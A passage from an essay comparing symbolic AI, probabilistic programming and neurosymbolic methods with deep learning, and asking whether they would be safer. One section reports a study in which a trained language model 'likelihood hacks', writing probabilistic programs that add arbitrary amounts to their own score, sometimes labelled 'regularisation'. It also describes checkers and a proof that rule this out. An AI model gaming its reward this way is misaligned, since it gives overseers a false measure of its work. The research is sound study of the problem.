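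So deep learning probably did not depend on the exact design that Google published in 2017. But all of these comparisons are between neural networks.

### Forty years of Cyc

The longest test of the opposite strategy is Cyc, Douglas Lenat's common-sense project. Lenat (1995) thought people had to write the knowledge by hand because textbooks and encyclopaedias leave out facts that readers already know. For example, half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. He therefore expected that people would have to enter a million or more such facts before a computer could learn the rest by reading.

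Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate how Cyc reasons by asking whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes people happy, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the parent is not smiling, derives a contradiction, and concludes that the parent probably is. The answer is only probable because almost all of the rules have exceptions. Cyc can then list every rule it used and where each one came from.

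By 2023 a team of about 50 had put 2,000 person-years into Cyc and written tens of millions of facts and rules. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the total at about 30 million assertions, at a cost of $200 million, and judges that the project failed. Lenat had hoped that by about 1995 Cyc would be able to learn largely by reading. In 2001 he expected it to know 100 million things by 2007. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use, but people still had to check each new assertion by hand.

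Cyc had customers. American intelligence agencies paid for a database of terrorist groups and attacks that analysts could query in restricted English. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to help researchers find patients who had undergone particular heart operations. But Cycorp, Lenat's company, never published results on a public benchmark, so outsiders could not tell how much common sense Cyc had.

Cyc also shows that a general method does not always benefit from more computing. It had a theorem prover that could in principle work on any question. The prover was so slow that it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and Cyc's developers turned it off around 2013. By then Cyc relied on more than 1,000 specialised reasoners, such as one for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they did the task quickly and often wrote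 another reasoner.

This is because the computation needed for this kind of search grows exponentially with the length of the argument. If ten rules might apply at each step, every extra step makes the search ten times larger, and a computer that is a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Chess programs face similar growth, but looking just a few moves further ahead makes them much stronger, while an unfinished proof is often useless.

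Human labour did not get cheaper the way computing did. Adding an assertion to Cyc cost about $5 before 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. That sevenfold drop took about three decades, and some of it may have come from entering easier facts, such as business rules that customers had already written down.

Cyc may not have been a fair test of symbolic AI, because it was one company with an unusual design and little outside scrutiny. The $200 million spent on it is small compared with what companies now spend on deep learning, but vastly more than AlexNet cost. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, calls Cyc neither a success nor a failure, and quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, who credits it with first demonstrating that symbolic reasoning could cover significant portions of common sense.

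Cyc's defenders can also say that nobody properly combined it with a system that learns. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus argued that rich knowledge made Cyc's reasoning potentially powerful, but that Cyc could not derive that knowledge from language or perception by itself. Lenat and Marcus later proposed that language models could translate English into Cyc's logic, while Cyc checked the models' answers and gave them true statements to learn from. In one of the rough early attempts, the team asked GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and GPT-3's translation had the date touching the object.

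Others are now trying a similar approach with better models. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) describe an initial experiment in which a language model suggests new words and concepts whenever a knowledge-based system has a gap in its knowledge, and the system checks the suggestions against what it already contains. If this works, hand-built knowledge may prove useful, but it would depend on deep learning having matured first.

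Language models also undermine Lenat's reason for entering common sense by hand, which was that people seldom write it down. People rarely state that the dead stay dead, but they write billions of sentences that make sense only if it is true, and a network trained to predict those sentences can learn it. In 2023 ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo kills himself, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Such mistakes have since become much rarer, without anyone writing rules to prevent them.

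### What large networks had achieved by December 2026

By late 2026 large neural networks were solving problems in areas where symbolic AI had once seemed stronger. An early sign came in July 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Both systems combined neural networks with symbolic software, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language.

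In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new Olympiad problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit.

In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the best human team solved 11. Researchers have since applied language models to open research problems.

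The 2024 result depended partly on symbolic software, which checked AlphaProof's proofs and did part of the reasoning in AlphaGeometry 2. But the 2025 models wrote their proofs without such help, at a level that decades of work on automated reasoning had not reached. To stay ahead, a rival that led in 2012 would have had to reach this level too or offer something that people valued more.

### Timing, order and lasting dominance

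Deep learning could have succeeded earlier or later than it did, and Sutton's argument doesn't imply a particular date. A well-funded group that knew the right techniques could have produced something like AlexNet on a supercomputer some years earlier, but not decades earlier, because of the amount of arithmetic involved. Without cheap graphics chips, the breakthrough might have come several years later.

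The evidence on whether another approach could have matured before deep learning varies by approach. Expert systems reached the market first, but Cyc suggests that hand-built logic needed more than money and time to become a general-purpose assistant. Cyc had both for four decades, and its main obstacles were reading ordinary language and searching efficiently. Probabilistic programming has had no comparable test. With faster samplers and better software in the 2000s, it might have become the standard method for tasks with little data, such as medical diagnosis, before deep learning arrived. Becoming as capable as a language model would have been much harder, and there is no good evidence that probabilistic programming would have done so.

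The least plausible scenario is that another approach stayed dominant through 2026. Neural networks had many inventors, several designs work well, and by 2012 a few people with two graphics cards could show how well the networks performed. To stay ahead, a rival would have had to keep improving until very late, or everyone would have had to ignore the neural networks' results. A rival's lasting dominance is plausible only if larger things had been different, for example if computing had stopped getting cheaper in the 1990s, or if governments had required AI systems to explain or prove their decisions before companies could sell them.

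## Would probabilistic programming have been safer?

Even if probabilistic programming could never have matched language models, it might still have been a safer way to build AI. ProbComp (2026), a research project that develops probabilistic languages, says that probabilistic programs, unlike neural networks, can report how uncertain their conclusions are, and that people can design, debug and test these programs piece by piece. We can better judge these claims by working through the arithmetic of one small program.

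### From an alarm to a fault

Suppose that 1 per cent of a factory's machines are faulty. An alarm sounds on 90 per cent of faulty machines and, by mistake, on 5 per cent of healthy ones. A probabilistic program for this needs two steps:

1. Sample the state of the machine: faulty with probability 1 per cent, otherwise healthy.
2. Observe the alarm: multiply the weight of this run by 0.9 if the machine is faulty and by 0.05 if it is healthy.

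Sampling makes a random choice about something unknown, and observing compares that choice with the data. Inference then calculates the probability that the machine is faulty given the alarm, by adding up the weights of all the runs in which it is faulty and dividing by the total weight. For one alarm, the faulty runs contribute 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and the healthy ones 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, so the probability of a fault is 0.009/0.0585, or 15.4 per cent.

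A second alarm, from a sensor whose mistakes have nothing to do with the first one's, multiplies the weights again. The same calculation is easier to follow with a million machines:

| | Faulty machines | Healthy machines | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| One alarm | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| Two independent alarms | 8,100 | 2,475 | 76.6% |

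Suppose only one alarm sounded, but the programmer wrote the second step twice. The arithmetic is the same as for two alarms, so the program reports 76.6 per cent when the right answer is 15.4. It doesn't crash or give a warning, and a manager who sees only the result has no reason to doubt it.

### Can people check the program?

The best argument for probabilistic programs is that their assumptions are written down. An engineer who reads the alarm program can find the 1 per cent, ask where it came from and change it. She can also see that the program treats the two sensors as independent. A neural network trained on maintenance records might behave as if the sensors were independent, but that assumption would not be written anywhere in it.

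The program's probabilities are only as accurate as those assumptions. If the assumptions are correct, 76.6 per cent of machines with two alarms will be faulty. But if the sensors share a power supply, a false alarm from one might be accompanied by a false alarm from the other half the time. In every million machines, 24,750 healthy ones would then set off both alarms instead of 2,475, and the true probability of a fault would be about 25 per cent, but the program would still report 76.6 per cent. The program also doesn't automatically become less certain when something happens that its author didn't include in the model, such as a technician testing the alarms.

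Engineers can also test the parts separately. For example, they can set the machine to "faulty", run the alarm step 1,000 times and check that about 900 alarms sound. ProbComp says its languages need about a twentieth as many lines as expert handwritten code, which would leave less to check. But tests of separate parts would miss the shared power supply, because each sensor's error rate is correct and the mistake is in how the program combines them.

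So a probabilistic program makes some mistakes easier to find than a neural network does, if somebody looks for them. This advantage is smaller than the phrase "programs that know what they don't know" suggests.

### Working out what a person wants

Some researchers want to use probabilistic programs to help AI systems understand people's goals. One approach is inverse planning, which infers the goal that would explain a person's actions, the reverse of working out which actions would achieve a goal.

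The usual model assumes that people mostly choose efficient actions but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × effort), where effort is the total needed to reach the goal if the person starts with that action. A high β means the person rarely wastes effort, and a β of 0 means they act at random.

Suppose a person is heading for either a kitchen on the left or a printer on the right. Stepping left makes the kitchen a 3-step trip and the printer a 5-step trip, while stepping right does the reverse. With β = 1, a person who wants the kitchen steps left with probability e⁻³/(e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or 88 per cent, and a person who wants the printer steps left with probability 12 per cent. If both goals are equally likely at first, one step left raises the probability of the kitchen to 88 per cent, and a second raises it to 98 per cent.

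*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extended this to instructions. Its system, CLIPS, watches a person move around a grid of locked doors and coloured keys, trying to reach one of four gems. The person then gives a possibly ambiguous instruction, such as asking for the red key when there are three red keys. For each gem, CLIPS plans what the person and a robot helper would do together, then uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to say those words if they had that plan in mind.

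The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 such problems and asked 100 people to judge 15 problems each.

| Who or what inferred the goal | Average probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|
| CLIPS, using actions and words | 0.74 |
| People | 0.67 |
| Inverse planning from words only | 0.55 |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images | 0.29 |

A blind guess would score 0.25, and a perfect score was impossible because some problems fitted more than one goal. CLIPS also had to choose how to help. About 97 per cent of the help it chose was right, and it found 97 per cent of the right options. GPT-4V's score is now only of historical interest, because it dates from 2023 and the researchers gave the model a single image of each problem and no worked examples.

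Two details matter more for safety than the scores. In one problem, the person asked the robot to unlock a red door when there were two. CLIPS was unsure which gem the person wanted, so it chose the door that led to both likely gems. The second detail is a flaw that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found in earlier methods. A robot that treats its own behaviour as evidence about the person's plan may conclude from having stood still that the person doesn't need help. They fixed this by changing one term in an equation, so that the robot learns only from the person's actions. Such a mistake would be much harder to find and remove in a neural network's weights.

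Zhi-Xuan, who now runs a laboratory at the National University of Singapore, hopes this kind of work will lead to AI systems that are easier to audit and have stronger guarantees. But inverse planning can only choose among the goals its author lists. If the person in the grid wanted to leave without a gem, CLIPS would still divide all the probability among the four gems. Researchers also often measure success by agreement with human observers. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people watched an agent move building blocks and judged which of two structures it was trying to make, or which action it would take. The model's answers had an impressive correlation of 0.88 with theirs, but people also misread each other's goals, and a system that copies their judgments will share some of their mistakes.

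### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna has used a probabilistic model called NET-VISA since 2018. The organisation's sensors pick up vibrations in rock, air and water, most of which are not caused by explosions. Its software has to work out which detections at different stations came from the same event, and where and when it happened.

NET-VISA does this with a model of where events tend to happen, how their signals travel and how likely each station is to detect them. It then searches for the set of events that best explains the detections. Its developers, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, designed the search specifically for this problem. In early tests, NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the existing software, and it found some that human analysts had missed.

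The organisation kept the older software and added NET-VISA alongside it. *Interactive analysis prospective on implementation of the NET-VISA* (Qorbani, Ali and colleagues, 2022) compares the first 1,200 days of NET-VISA's use with two earlier periods of the same length. The analysts' bulletin contained 4.6 per cent more events, and the number of "scanned" events, the category that NET-VISA feeds, rose by 17.9 per cent. The paper considers other explanations, such as changes in seismic activity, and concludes that NET-VISA was responsible. The gain in the bulletin was probably smaller than in the early tests because analysts were already catching many of the events that the older software missed.

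Progress since then has been cautious. In *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) were still testing a version for fuller use, with a human analyst reviewing its results. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that experts worried its weekly retraining might go wrong and interrupt operations. The developers tried training it on about ten years of data instead of three months. In an eight-week test, Shashkin and colleagues found that its overlap with the analysts' bulletin rose slightly, from 0.770 to 0.780.

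NET-VISA shows that a probabilistic model can do an important job for years. It is weaker evidence that such models are safe by themselves, because analysts review its results and its search returns the most probable set of events it can find, without a full account of how uncertain that set is. It also does only one job, whose physics scientists understood well before anyone wrote the model.

### Why inference gets expensive

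Inference for one machine compares two possibilities, faulty and healthy. Ten machines have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of states, and 50 machines have about a million billion. If the machines fail independently, a program can consider them one at a time. It can't do this if they share a power supply, because an alarm on one machine then affects what the program should conclude about the others.

Random sampling avoids listing every combination, but it can still be slow. The simplest sampler runs the program forwards many times and keeps the runs that match the data. One machine's alarm sounds in 5.85 per cent of runs, so if ten separate machines all sound their alarms, only about one run in 2 trillion will match. Better samplers improve their guesses gradually, but no known method is fast on every model.

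Inverse planning takes even more computation, because every possible goal needs its own plan. CLIPS could check all the goals in its experiments, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this approach breaks down when there are too many goals, plans and commands. If a person might want any combination of items from a set of 20 household objects, there are already more than a million possible goals. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a method that takes less computation because it avoids running a slow planner for every goal. A language model writes short Python programs that might describe someone's routine, and Bayesian inference then weights the programs by how well they predict what the person has done so far.

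Faster hardware and software help too, as GenJAX showed. *Scaling Bayesian inference for generative models via probabilistic programming* (Loula Guimarães de Campos, 2025) develops models of data tables that can handle hundreds of millions of rows on GPUs. But long tables are relatively easy to handle, since a GPU can process many rows at once. A model of a city, in which traffic, weather and people's plans all affect each other, would be much harder to scale.

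The amount of computation inference requires affects safety as well as speed. Large models need approximate inference, and a sampler that gets stuck near one explanation may assign it a high probability even if every assumption in the program is right. An engineer can't find this error by reading the program, because it arises during sampling.

### Who writes the model?

A model of a factory alarm takes a few lines of code, but somebody has to write a model for every new problem, and few people know how. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, used a language model to write them. For most problems, he described the task in plain English, had the language model write 1,024 programs, and combined their answers, giving more weight to programs that made the observed data more probable.

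In one problem, someone had recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and wanted to know the chance of rain the next day. Many of the programs treated each day as independent and answered about 36 per cent. Others assumed that consecutive days tend to be alike and answered about 67 per cent. A plain average of the answers was 57 per cent. The weighted answer was 79 per cent, mainly because of one program that linked several days in a row. All the programs used the same data, so their answers differed because of their assumptions, which a person could find by reading the programs.

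Other problems were harder. To estimate how much gold there was along a rod, Domke needed 16,384 programs, of which only 192 worked with a small dataset and 71 with a larger one. He had deliberately left out part of the description of the data, and a newer language model would probably do better than the 2024 one he used. But each working program still needs its own inference, which in these experiments meant running a sampler twice for 10,000 steps.

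Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, has made the broadest case for combining the two technologies. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) argues that language models should translate words into probabilistic programs and leave the reasoning to probabilistic inference. In one experiment, people read descriptions of a table with stacks of red and yellow blocks and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if somebody bumped the table. His team had a language model turn each description into a small physics simulation, and the simulations predicted people's judgments well.

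A later prototype also chooses what to include in the model. Given the results of some canoe races and asked how strong one paddler is, it writes a program with variables for strength and effort. If told that a paddler has a stomach virus, it adds a link between illness and performance. Tenenbaum reports that its answers were much closer to people's answers than a language model's alone were. He prefers small programs written for a single question because inference in one model of the whole world would be intractable. He also admits that people wrote at least part of the models behind his field's most accurate results.

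Part of Tenenbaum's case rests on the failures of older language models. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 could not play tic-tac-toe properly, although it did very well in a hard mathematics contest. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored below 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders. A study published in January 2025, and first released as a preprint in 2023, found that language models were poor at judging whether towers of blocks would fall. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the examples don't show what current ones can't do. Tenenbaum's complaint is that language models do brilliantly on some hard tasks and badly on some easy ones, so recent proofs of famous theorems don't settle the matter either. To apply the complaint to today's models, someone would have to repeat the easy tests on them.

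The argument for explicit models doesn't depend on those failures, because a program that lists its assumptions would be easier to check even if a language model always gave the right answer. But Tenenbaum mostly measures success by resemblance to human judgment, which isn't the same as safety. The block-tower simulations that best match human judgment reproduce people's illusions, classifying some stable towers as unstable. His proposal also has a neural network choose the assumptions, so that network would need checking.

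### Programs that cheat on their score

Domke's method relies on a score that each program calculates for its own fit to the data, which is reasonable as long as nothing exploits that score. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers train a language model to raise it.

The main task was to model three coin flips. There are eight possible results, and an honest program has to divide a total probability of 1 among them. The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability the program gave to the actual result. A program that assumes a fair coin gives every result a probability of 1/8, so its reward is ln(1/8), or about −2.1. No honest program can score above 0, because no probability is greater than 1 and ln 1 = 0.

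The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, to write these programs in PyMC, a popular probabilistic language. The model wrote up to 800 programs in each step, and training made it more likely to write programs like the ones with the highest rewards. They ran this training twice, for 29 and 28 steps. Every five steps they sampled 5 to 10 programs, ran each one on all eight results, and checked whether the probabilities added up to 1.

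By step 5 in both runs, one of the eight sampled programs failed this test. Some programs received rewards between +7 and +20, the maximum the researchers allowed. A reward of +7 means the program gave the result a "probability" of about 1,100.

All the programs with rewards above +3 used a command that can add any amount to the score. Statisticians have good uses for it, such as including an expert's opinion. One generated program used it to add 9.21 regardless of the data, which multiplied every probability by about 10,000. Others labelled the extra amount "regularisation", the name of a respectable technique for keeping models simple.

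Karwowski and colleagues call this likelihood hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. Probabilistic programs are therefore vulnerable to one of the main problems with training neural networks, at least when a neural network writes them.

The experiment doesn't show that cheating became common, however. Only 64 of 17,522 working programs in the first run scored above 0, and 42 of 17,042 in the second. The prompt also listed the scoring command among the things the model could use, and one program in the first batch cheated before training could have had any effect. In a separate test of seven language models without this training, just under 1 per cent of programs seemed to cheat. Qwen3-4B wasn't one of the seven, so it is hard to tell how much the training increased its cheating.

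A second experiment produced a more extreme example. A model with 7 billion weights had to write programs that fit a straight line to data. One program added the squares of its own errors to its score, so it scored higher the worse it fitted the data. It earned a reward of 1,842, compared with an average of −2.9. But the model didn't learn to repeat such tricks reliably, and it gradually settled on a few ordinary programs.

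### Ruling out the cheating

Because these programs are explicit, the researchers could define cheating exactly. A program is honest in their sense if its probabilities for all possible data add up to 100 per cent. The alarm program passes this test, since it gives 5.85 per cent to an alarm and 94.15 per cent to silence. The version that counts the observation twice fails, since it gives 1.06 per cent to an alarm and 89.36 per cent to silence, a total of only about 90 per cent. The test detects this mistake even though the mistake lowers the program's score.

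Checking every possible result is practical for three coin flips but not for most real data. Karwowski and colleagues therefore designed a small language with three restrictions:

- A program must observe each piece of data exactly once, and can't use it for anything else beforehand.
- It can't add arbitrary amounts to its score.
- It can only compare data with proper probability distributions, whose own totals are 1.

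They proved that no program in this language can cheat in their sense. They considered each way of building a program in turn. A single observation has a total of 1 because its distribution sums to 1. When one piece of a program follows another, summing over the second piece's data gives 1 whatever happened in the first, so the combined total equals the first piece's total, which is also 1. The total for a choice between two branches is a weighted average of the branches' totals, so it is 1 too. Every program in the language is built from these pieces, so its total is also 1.

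A program's score is trustworthy because, on average over new data, it rises only if the program's probabilities come closer to the real ones. Nobody has a comparable rule for the weights of a neural network, and this difference is probably the best evidence that explicit programs can be made safer than networks.

The practical tools are less complete than the proof. SafePyMC, a checker for PyMC, rejected all 20 cheating programs in a chosen set and accepted the one honest program it was tested on. It can't catch everything, because a PyMC program can alter itself while it runs. SafeStan checks programs in Stan, a stricter language. In a training run of 4,800 programs, part of SafeStan penalised eight, five of them only because a comment mentioned the forbidden command. Of 961 programs sampled from training runs without checks, 11 had the wrong total, compared with none of 638 from runs with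 either SafeStan's checks or a language model acting as a judge.

A safe language is useful only if people can write the models they need in it. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models from textbooks, tutorials and other public sources, had a language model try to translate them, and ran the translations to confirm that the results matched. SafeStan could accept 721, or 62 per cent, either unchanged or after small mechanical edits. They estimate that this would rise to 79.5 per cent if starting assumptions that don't add up to 1 were replaced with very broad ones that do, and if the language had a built-in way to combine several distributions. The models that would still need larger changes include some hidden Markov models, the type BBN used in the speech contests of the 1980s.

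The proof also does not show that a model is correct. A program in the safe language can still wrongly assume that half of all machines are faulty, or that two sensors are independent when they share a power supply. It can also count one alarm twice if a clerk entered it under two names.

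## Would neurosymbolic systems have been safer?

A probabilistic program can reason about an alarm once someone has entered the fact that it sounded. A self-driving car's camera supplies only pixels, and nobody has written rules that turn pixels into facts such as "there is a pedestrian ahead" nearly as well as a neural network does. A neurosymbolic system uses a neural network for that step and explicit rules for some of the rest. How much safer this makes it depends on which decisions the rules control.

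### Adding handwritten digits

In one kind of design, a network supplies the inputs to a logic program. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for this and used it to add two handwritten digits. People write the rule for adding the digits, and the network learns to read them from pairs of images labeled only with the correct sum.

Suppose the network thinks the first image is probably a 3 but might be an 8, and the second is probably a 5 but might be a 6. The program multiplies the probabilities for each combination:

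| | Second digit is 5 (90%) | Second digit is 6 (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| **First digit is 3 (80%)** | Sum is 8 (72%) | Sum is 9 (8%) |
| **First digit is 8 (20%)** | Sum is 13 (18%) | Sum is 14 (2%) |

If the correct sum is 8, the program calculates how the probability of 8 depends on the probability the network assigns to each digit. For example, raising the probability of a 3 by one percentage point might raise the probability of 8 by 0.9 points. Backpropagation then uses these results to work out how to adjust the network's weights.

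DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network trained to predict the sum directly from two images. After a small change to the program, it could also add three-digit numbers without further training, which the ordinary network could not do. Its accuracy fell somewhat on these longer sums, because a single misread digit makes the answer wrong. A network that reads 98 per cent of digits correctly will read all six digits in a pair of three-digit numbers correctly only about 89 per cent of the time.

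The rule guarantees only that the answer follows from the digits the program identifies. If the program classifies the images as a 3 and a 5 with certainty, it cannot answer 9, but it may have misclassified the images.

### A network that proposes and a checker that decides

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved some of the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad problems, uses a neural network to propose proof steps and a symbolic checker to accept or reject them. The steps are written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. AlphaProof searches through many sequences of steps, and training makes the network more likely to propose steps like those that led to complete proofs. If 99 of every 100 proposals are nonsense, AlphaProof wastes time but does not prove anything false.

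If the checker has no bugs, every proof it accepts establishes the formal statement, no matter how the network found the proof. This also makes the training reward hard to cheat. But AlphaProof may fail to find a proof, and the formal statement may not mean what people intended. For instance, Lean's main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 to avoid treating division as a special case, so one can validly prove in Lean that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, namely x = 0. No such number exists in ordinary mathematics. AlphaProof therefore relied on people to translate the Olympiad problems correctly.

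The method suits mathematics and verified software, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. It is less suited to tasks such as writing to a grieving customer, because no program can check whether the letter is tactful.

### Blocking forbidden actions

A third design lets a network choose actions but puts a rule layer, called a shield, between the network and the world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one automatically for a system that learns by trial and error.

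Suppose such a system controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and once opened it has to stay open for three seconds. The shield lets the valve open at 94 litres, because at most 6 more will flow in, but blocks it from opening at 95, because the tank could overflow. A rule that waited until the tank was full would act too late, because the valve might still have to stay open.

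To build a shield, engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen. Software converts it into a safety automaton, which is a set of states, some of them marked safe, with rules for moving between them. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a system as satisfying the requirement only if it does so no matter how the environment behaves.

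So the system will not break the requirement, however badly the network has learned, as long as the engineers' model of the environment is right. If 3 litres a second can in fact flow in, opening the valve at 94 litres may cause an overflow. The 2017 paper says the method's main downside is that it needs some model of which actions are unsafe. In its experiments, the shielded systems performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned better.

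A tank's shield needs one number from a gauge, but a car's shield needs data on whether there is a pedestrian ahead, which usually has to come from a neural network.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Unfortunately, a network can learn to supply wrong facts that lead to right answers. Suppose a neurosymbolic system looks at two handwritten bits, and during training people tell it only whether the bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 makes no mistakes:

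| Bits in the images | Bits the network reads | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | No |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Yes |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | No |

More training examples would not help, because the table already covers every case. A different task, such as adding the bits, would help, because the swapped network would answer 2 for a pair of zeros and training would correct it.

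Marconato, Vergari and colleagues analysed such errors, which researchers call reasoning shortcuts, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). Their main example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still makes the car stop every time it should. But if engineers reused the network in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights in emergencies, the ambulance would then drive at pedestrians while following its rules perfectly, because the network would identify them as red lights.

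A shortcut can be harmless while the task stays the same. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door. The agent can confuse the two objects without losing reward, because it needs both.

But shortcuts undermine two of the main safety arguments for neurosymbolic systems, that their decisions can be explained and that their behavior can be verified. An engineer who asks why the car stopped gets a clear explanation that the light was red, even though there was no light. And a proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active doesn't show that it stops for pedestrians if that concept doesn't detect them.

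### How often networks take shortcuts

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog and two other neurosymbolic designs. One task was to determine whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s, and the training data included every combination. They trained systems of each design until 30 had nearly perfect scores, and all 90 had taken shortcuts. When the task was to add two digits, between 83 and 100 per cent of the systems took shortcuts, depending on the design.

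None of them took shortcuts once the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately. If the same network reads three bits one at a time, it can still swap 0 and 1, but it then reads three 0s as three 1s and gives the wrong answer. With two bits, the answer would still be right, so the swap would go unnoticed.

Reading digits separately did not ensure that the systems identified them correctly when the training data were incomplete. In another test, the researchers trained the systems on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each made up of two even digits or two odd ones. They measured performance with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 100. The three designs scored between 85 and 99 on the sums, but below 1 on the digits.

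The most realistic test used photographs from real driving. DeepProbLog had to choose between actions such as stopping and turning left, using 21 concepts such as whether the road was clear.

| How the researchers trained DeepProbLog | Score on actions | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| With correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty for using too few concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
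| With labelled concepts and the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Some of the errors behind the score of 39.4 come from concepts that are hard to recognise, not from shortcuts. A network that the researchers trained only to recognise the concepts scored 60.3, so the gap of about 21 points is a better guide to how much DeepProbLog lost by learning from actions alone. Labelling the concepts closed the gap but made the choice of actions slightly worse, so a developer who cared only about the score for actions would have left the labels out.

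### Preventing shortcuts

A few well-chosen training examples can sometimes remove a shortcut. Suppose the only examples are a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding a pair of 5s with the sum 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 then fixes 3 and 2.

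A second task that uses the same concepts can also help. In the 2023 experiments, systems that learned only to add a few pairs of digits scored 0 on the digits, while systems that learned to add and multiply them scored at least 98.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but this takes a lot of work, and in the worst case people have to label every combination of them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces this work by using prototypes. People label a few examples of each concept, and the network classifies new images by how closely they resemble those examples. Engineers can also check for possible shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether a given set of rules allows shortcuts, and how much computation it takes to find out.

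If a shortcut can't be removed, the system should at least represent uncertainty about the concepts it affects. Many neurosymbolic systems can't represent the right kind. Suppose the two-bit system is given a 1 and a 0. Since it can't distinguish the correct reading from the swapped one, it should give "1 and 0" and "0 and 1" a probability of 50 per cent each. But many designs treat the bits as independent, so if each bit has a 50 per cent chance of being 1, all four combinations get 25 per cent, including "1 and 1" and "0 and 0". Those two give the wrong answer, so training pushes the network towards certainty in one reading, which may be the swapped one.

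One solution is to train five to ten networks and encourage them to find different readings. If they all recognise green lights but disagree about pedestrians, engineers know which concept to distrust and which images to label next.

None of this has solved the problem for driving. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on the driving photographs, including labelled concepts and prototypes, and none prevented every shortcut. They think large networks already trained on captioned images may separate basic concepts better, but also cite cases where such networks missed simple ones.

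These experiments are harsher than normal engineering in one respect. A car company would train its pedestrian detector on labelled pedestrians, rather than have it learn what a pedestrian is from when drivers stop. Shortcuts are more worrying for concepts that are hard to label, such as whether a person has agreed to something.

### A robot that stacks blocks

Hybrids can still be much better than pure networks at tasks with clear rules. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a simulated robot arm that played Towers of Hanoi. The arm had to move a stack of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

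The hybrid learned the rules from 50 demonstrations of single moves, labeled by people. A conventional planning program chose the sequence of moves, and small neural networks controlled the arm. The researchers compared the hybrid with π0, a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. They trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. They tested one version that had to plan the moves itself and another that received a perfect plan step by step.

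| | Hybrid | π0 | π0 with a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a single move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
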